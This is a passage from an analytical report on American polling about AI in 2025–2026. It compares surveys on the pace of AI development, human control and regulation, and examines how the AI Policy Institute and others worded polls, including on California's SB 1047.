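|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 | 75 |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71 | 27 | 2 | – | 71 |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 74 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64 | 27 | 8 | – | 65 |

The share saying "too fast" in YouGov's polls probably fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks because the answer options differed. The second poll offered "don't know", which 12% chose, while the published answers to the first add up to 100% without an unsure group. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was slightly higher in the second poll. That share is almost identical to Pew's, so a matched opt-in sample and a probability-based one gave nearly the same result on this question.

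AP-NORC's 64% is close to the other polls' figures, but lower once their unsure respondents are excluded. Most of the difference is among Republicans. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats chose "too fast". In YouGov's two polls, 68% and 66% of Republicans did, and 77% and 71% of Democrats. AP-NORC asked about AI development in the United States, which may have made some Republicans think of competition with China. Republicans may also have changed their minds over the summer. President Trump had argued against slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage.

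The polls disagree more about age. In early May, YouGov found that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. AP-NORC found more concern among under-30s than among people aged 60 and over. YouGov also shows little sign of the pessimism that Pew and Gallup found among young adults. In its spring poll, 44% of under-30s expected AI to affect society negatively, the same share as among people aged 65 and over. Wording, timing and YouGov's reliance on volunteers may all contribute to these differences. The probability-based polls are the better guide to age differences, because young adults are one of the groups for which Pew found the largest errors in opt-in polls.

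### Human control and who should provide it

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the U.S. government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Most also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation. Republicans cared more about the economy and foreign competition, and Democrats more about the environment.

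YouGov found a similar level of worry in spring, when 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making". But "human control" can mean anything from a person reviewing a loan decision to the ability to shut down a powerful system. AP-NORC's respondents also rated each goal separately, so they could call both human control and innovation very important without choosing between them.

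Few Americans trust politicians to deal with AI. In the same poll, 31% approved of how Trump was handling it and 67% disapproved. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, while nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI.

### Before and after the autumn warnings

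Gallup finished its 2026 interviews on May 11 and Pew on June 28, so neither survey could measure reactions to the public warnings that AI company staff and leaders made that autumn. By the time AP-NORC began interviewing, some of those leaders had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

Quinnipiac provides the best before-and-after comparison because it asked the same question in March and September. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. The warnings evidently had not changed this view much by late September. But they were about larger dangers, and people can worry more about those without expecting their own lives to get worse.

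Some evidence suggests that concern about those dangers is growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a September 18–21 poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The expectation of benefits may help explain why few people wanted development to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

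The gap between the parties may have widened more than overall concern rose. In Pew's June survey, Democrats were seven points more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited about AI. In September, the gap was 24 points on YouGov's question about serious risks and 22 on AP-NORC's question about speed. The three questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. If Bentley and Gallup keep their usual schedule, their first survey since the warnings will be in May 2027.

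## The AI Policy Institute and the use of polls in arguments over AI law

The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that uses polls to argue for stricter AI laws. Its surveys regularly find large majorities for regulation, and so do polls by universities and others with no declared side in the debate. The size of the majority is much less certain. In 2024, two polls taken five weeks apart asked likely California voters about the same AI safety bill but described it very differently, and support was 28% in one and 62% in the other.

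### Founder, funding and aims

Daniel Colson, who had co-founded a financial technology company, started the institute in 2023. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, the institute said the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. Its main aim is to prevent catastrophes, including human extinction. Colson also runs the AI Policy Network, a separate lobbying group.

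In an appeal for donations towards its 2026 budget of $3.87 million, the AI Policy Institute reported raising about $2.3 million in the previous 12 months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1.635 million of this. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the source of that money.

YouGov conducted the institute's first poll. The institute now runs its own surveys, using opt-in panels supplied by Cint. The institute says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. That is some support for its choice of panel, but it doesn't show whether the questions were fair, because YouGov used the same wording.

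### Slowing AI and trusting executives, 2023

The launch poll's best-known result was that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists the wording of this question and similar ones the institute asked that year.

| AI Policy Institute question, 2023 | For slowing or pausing (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|
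| "We should go slowly and deliberately", or "We should speed up development" (after brief arguments) | 82 | 8 |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment" of AI, or "more quickly develop and deploy" it | 72 | 12 |
| Whether stopping AI progress, or slowing it a lot, would be "a good thing" | 62 | 26 |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49 | 25 |

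The announcement may have mixed up two questions, because the 8% in this list belongs to the first row and the 72% to the second. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) repeated both figures. The error would be small, but the results differ widely between rows. Most people favoured going "slowly and deliberately", which commits them to very little, while just under half supported a legal pause. None of the four questions offered a middle option. When the polling company Public First let people say that development should continue at about the same pace, 39% chose that answer and 33% wanted to slow down.

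The institute also reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Respondents had to agree or disagree that "tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so this wording probably raised the figure. The distrust is real, though, since about three-quarters of respondents to Quinnipiac's more neutral question said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

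Support for a federal AI agency depended more on the answer options. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 56% supported one in the launch poll, 14% opposed it and 30% were unsure. Two months later, Vanderbilt University (2023) asked a similar question and reported 62% support and 38% opposition, with no unsure group. If the two samples were comparable, most of the unsure voters would have opposed the agency when pressed, so the institute's four-to-one ratio of support to opposition left out many voters with weakly held doubts.

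### The June 2026 poll

The institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters tested several versions of the argument over regulation. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for the stricter option falls as the alternative becomes more moderate:

- 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation.
- 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review.
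- 62% preferred standards led by government and 24% preferred standards led by companies.

The first result is the least useful because the option for standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option for no regulation left users responsible for any illegal activity. The question about review is closer to the real dispute, because federal proposals at the time differed on whether to require review.

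The survey's highest figure was the 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The statement mentioned no cost or method, so it is hard to see why many people would disagree.

The survey's age results should also be treated with caution. The institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI. In Pew's survey the same month, the figures were 55% for adults under 30 and 59% for the oldest group. The questions and populations differ, but the institute's use of opt-in panels may also contribute to its larger age gap, and opt-in panels may affect YouGov's age results too.

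### How a sponsor can influence the answers

An advocacy group affects its poll results by choosing what to ask about. The AI Policy Institute concentrates on catastrophic risks, although AI Impacts found in 2023 that people more readily thought of misinformation, job losses and surveillance. A question's preamble can also give respondents a reason to support a proposal. In a January 2025 survey, the institute told respondents that a federal standards agency was "strapped for federal funding" before raising a proposal for a foundation to support the agency's work (AI Policy Institute, 2025).

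Many of the institute's questions give arguments for and against a policy, which is fairer than giving only one side, but the sponsor still chooses the arguments. In the same survey, 64% agreed with supporters of cybersecurity requirements for AI and 15% with opponents, who were described as arguing that the rules would burden innovation and limit access to AI. Opponents might have preferred to argue that the rules would not work.

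### California's SB 1047: one bill, two majorities

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers spending more than $100 million on training an AI model to take safety precautions. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused or threatened serious harm if the developer had ignored its safety plan or fallen short of industry practice.

The AI Policy Institute's first poll on SB 1047, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), found 59% in favour. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision that found only 28% in favour. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the poll's full wording. The institute then wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose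 it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll, 2024 | Description of the bill | Arguments given | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 9 | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if developers "did not take appropriate precautions" | Both sides | 59 | 20 |
| Bold Decision, August 9–12 | A new state agency, with fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for "small startup companies" | Opponents only | 28 | 46 |
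| AI Policy Institute and Ball, September 13–14 | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general | Both sides | 62 | 25 |

Bold Decision's question was misleading. It presented small startups as the bill's targets, despite the $100 million threshold, and included no argument for the bill. Bold Decision had also told respondents in the previous question that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told The American Prospect that the question about the bill was a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Chamber spokeswoman replied that the question used language from the bill.

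Critics had also objected to earlier polls showing support for the bill, and the institute presented its work with Ball as a response. The new wording described the bill's enforcement powers more fully and included opponents' concerns about open-source AI and concentrated power. Support was still 62%, a change from July well within the margin of error, so the institute's original wording does not seem to have created the majority.

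But support for the bill fell as the September survey went on. After a fuller set of arguments, 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents. After respondents saw prominent names on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The lead fell from 37 points on the first question to 15, which suggests that many people had no firm view of the bill. The "2.5x" in the institute's headline came from the first question.

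Other supporters of SB 1047 used polls in the same campaign. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll in May that found 77% support. In early August, while the AI company Anthropic was seeking changes, an AI Policy Institute poll found that 65% supported the bill as written. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the July poll, 52% had wanted him to sign it and 14% had wanted a veto.

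The bill's central idea, that the government should require companies to test their most advanced AI systems for safety, remained popular the following summer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank that was not part of the fight over the bill, had YouGov survey 1,601 Californians, and they supported such a requirement.

### What other polls find on regulation

National polls by other sponsors also find much more support for regulation than opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of adults in February and March thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The Annenberg topline puts the figure at 68% in June and July, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)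 asked whether people wanted more regulation or less.

Trade-off questions make respondents choose between two desirable things, such as safety and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes one that Gallup asked in 2025 in a survey separate from its work with Bentley.

| Poll | Answer favouring regulation | % | Opposite answer | % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
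| Annenberg, Feb.–March 2026 | Government has done "too little" | 65 | "Too much" | 8 |
| Navigator, October 2026 | More regulation | 66 | Less regulation | 12 |
| Rutgers, July–August 2026 | Strict regulation because of potential risks | 59 | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 25 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Maintain safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80 | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if it means fewer rules | 9 |
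| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Support independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86 | Oppose them | 9 |

Saying that AI might develop more slowly does not necessarily reduce support for rules, since the two highest figures come from questions that said this. The description of the rules seems to matter more. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which implies that they already exist, and Quinnipiac asked about independent standards. Rutgers asked about "strict" regulation and offered an attractive reason to oppose it, promoting innovation. Rutgers also did not select its sample randomly, but the wording alone could explain much of the gap. None of these polls asked people to give up anything specific, such as a new medicine or a cheaper service.

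The sponsors' politics do not explain the pattern. Navigator is aligned with Democrats, but Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American leadership in AI and has no obvious interest in exaggerating support for slower development. Annenberg, Quinnipiac and Rutgers are academic pollsters. In June, the AI Policy Institute found support for federal oversight ranging from 59% to 78%, which is not unusually high compared with these pollsters' results.

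People who want AI regulated do not necessarily trust the government to do it. In May 2026, two-thirds of adults thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it. Some support for regulation may therefore be support for outside checks on companies, which would not necessarily extend to a new federal agency.

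### Polls in Congress, campaigns and the press

In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. There is little public evidence that polls influenced the vote. The institute says it has delivered polling directly to senior policymakers, and it claims substantial credit for getting members of Congress to discuss advanced AI. But the account it gives donors of its achievements does not mention the ban, and the institute has an interest in presenting its work as influential.

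Both sides of that dispute can also cite polls. In June 2026, the institute found that 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress does and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to. These results are compatible because people can prefer a national law without wanting to block state laws in the meantime.

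Polls became campaign material in 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported that 81% of likely voters in ten toss-up House districts preferred "guardrails" and 8% no regulation. In May, the Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) used a survey of one California district to criticise its Republican congressman, Jay Obernolte, for trying to weaken state AI protections. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, accused the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research of using "leading questions and false choices" to test campaign messages. ITIF accepted, however, that the public's economic worries were real.

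Most documented uses of the Bentley–Gallup figures are in the press. The press page for Bentley University's *Business in Society Report* lists a television station's story on a Texas House race that cited the 13% who thought AI did more good than harm. A later version of the page includes an Epoch Times story about votes on data centres. Neither example shows a lawmaker using the survey to write or defend a bill.

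### Does support for regulation change votes?

The main objection to using these polls as political evidence concerns salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others. A voter can favour strict AI rules and still choose a candidate because of the cost of living. In the institute's own July 2024 poll, 47% of Californians said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, and 16% said it would make them less likely. These answers probably overstate the bill's importance to voters, because respondents had just answered a dozen questions about it.

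AI has quickly become a more important issue to Americans since 2023, when fewer than 1% named it as the country's most important problem. In Navigator polls that asked people to choose five priorities for the president and Congress, the share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% chose.

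The November 2026 election results support the objection for contests between candidates. Transformer, a publication covering AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that pro-safety campaign groups had done well and the industry's groups poorly. Voters may have had little reason to choose a party because of AI. Earlier in the year, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump. The share answering "about the same" was highest for AI regulation, at 24%.

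Ballot measures on data centres let voters act on one AI issue without weighing it against others. The Epoch Times headline on Bentley's list gave the count as 38 to 1 against data centres, with more results to come. Annenberg had already found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in late winter to 61% in summer. But many opponents may be open to compromise. In the institute's June poll, 57% preferred a local ban to data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred the ban when the alternative included safety requirements and job protections.
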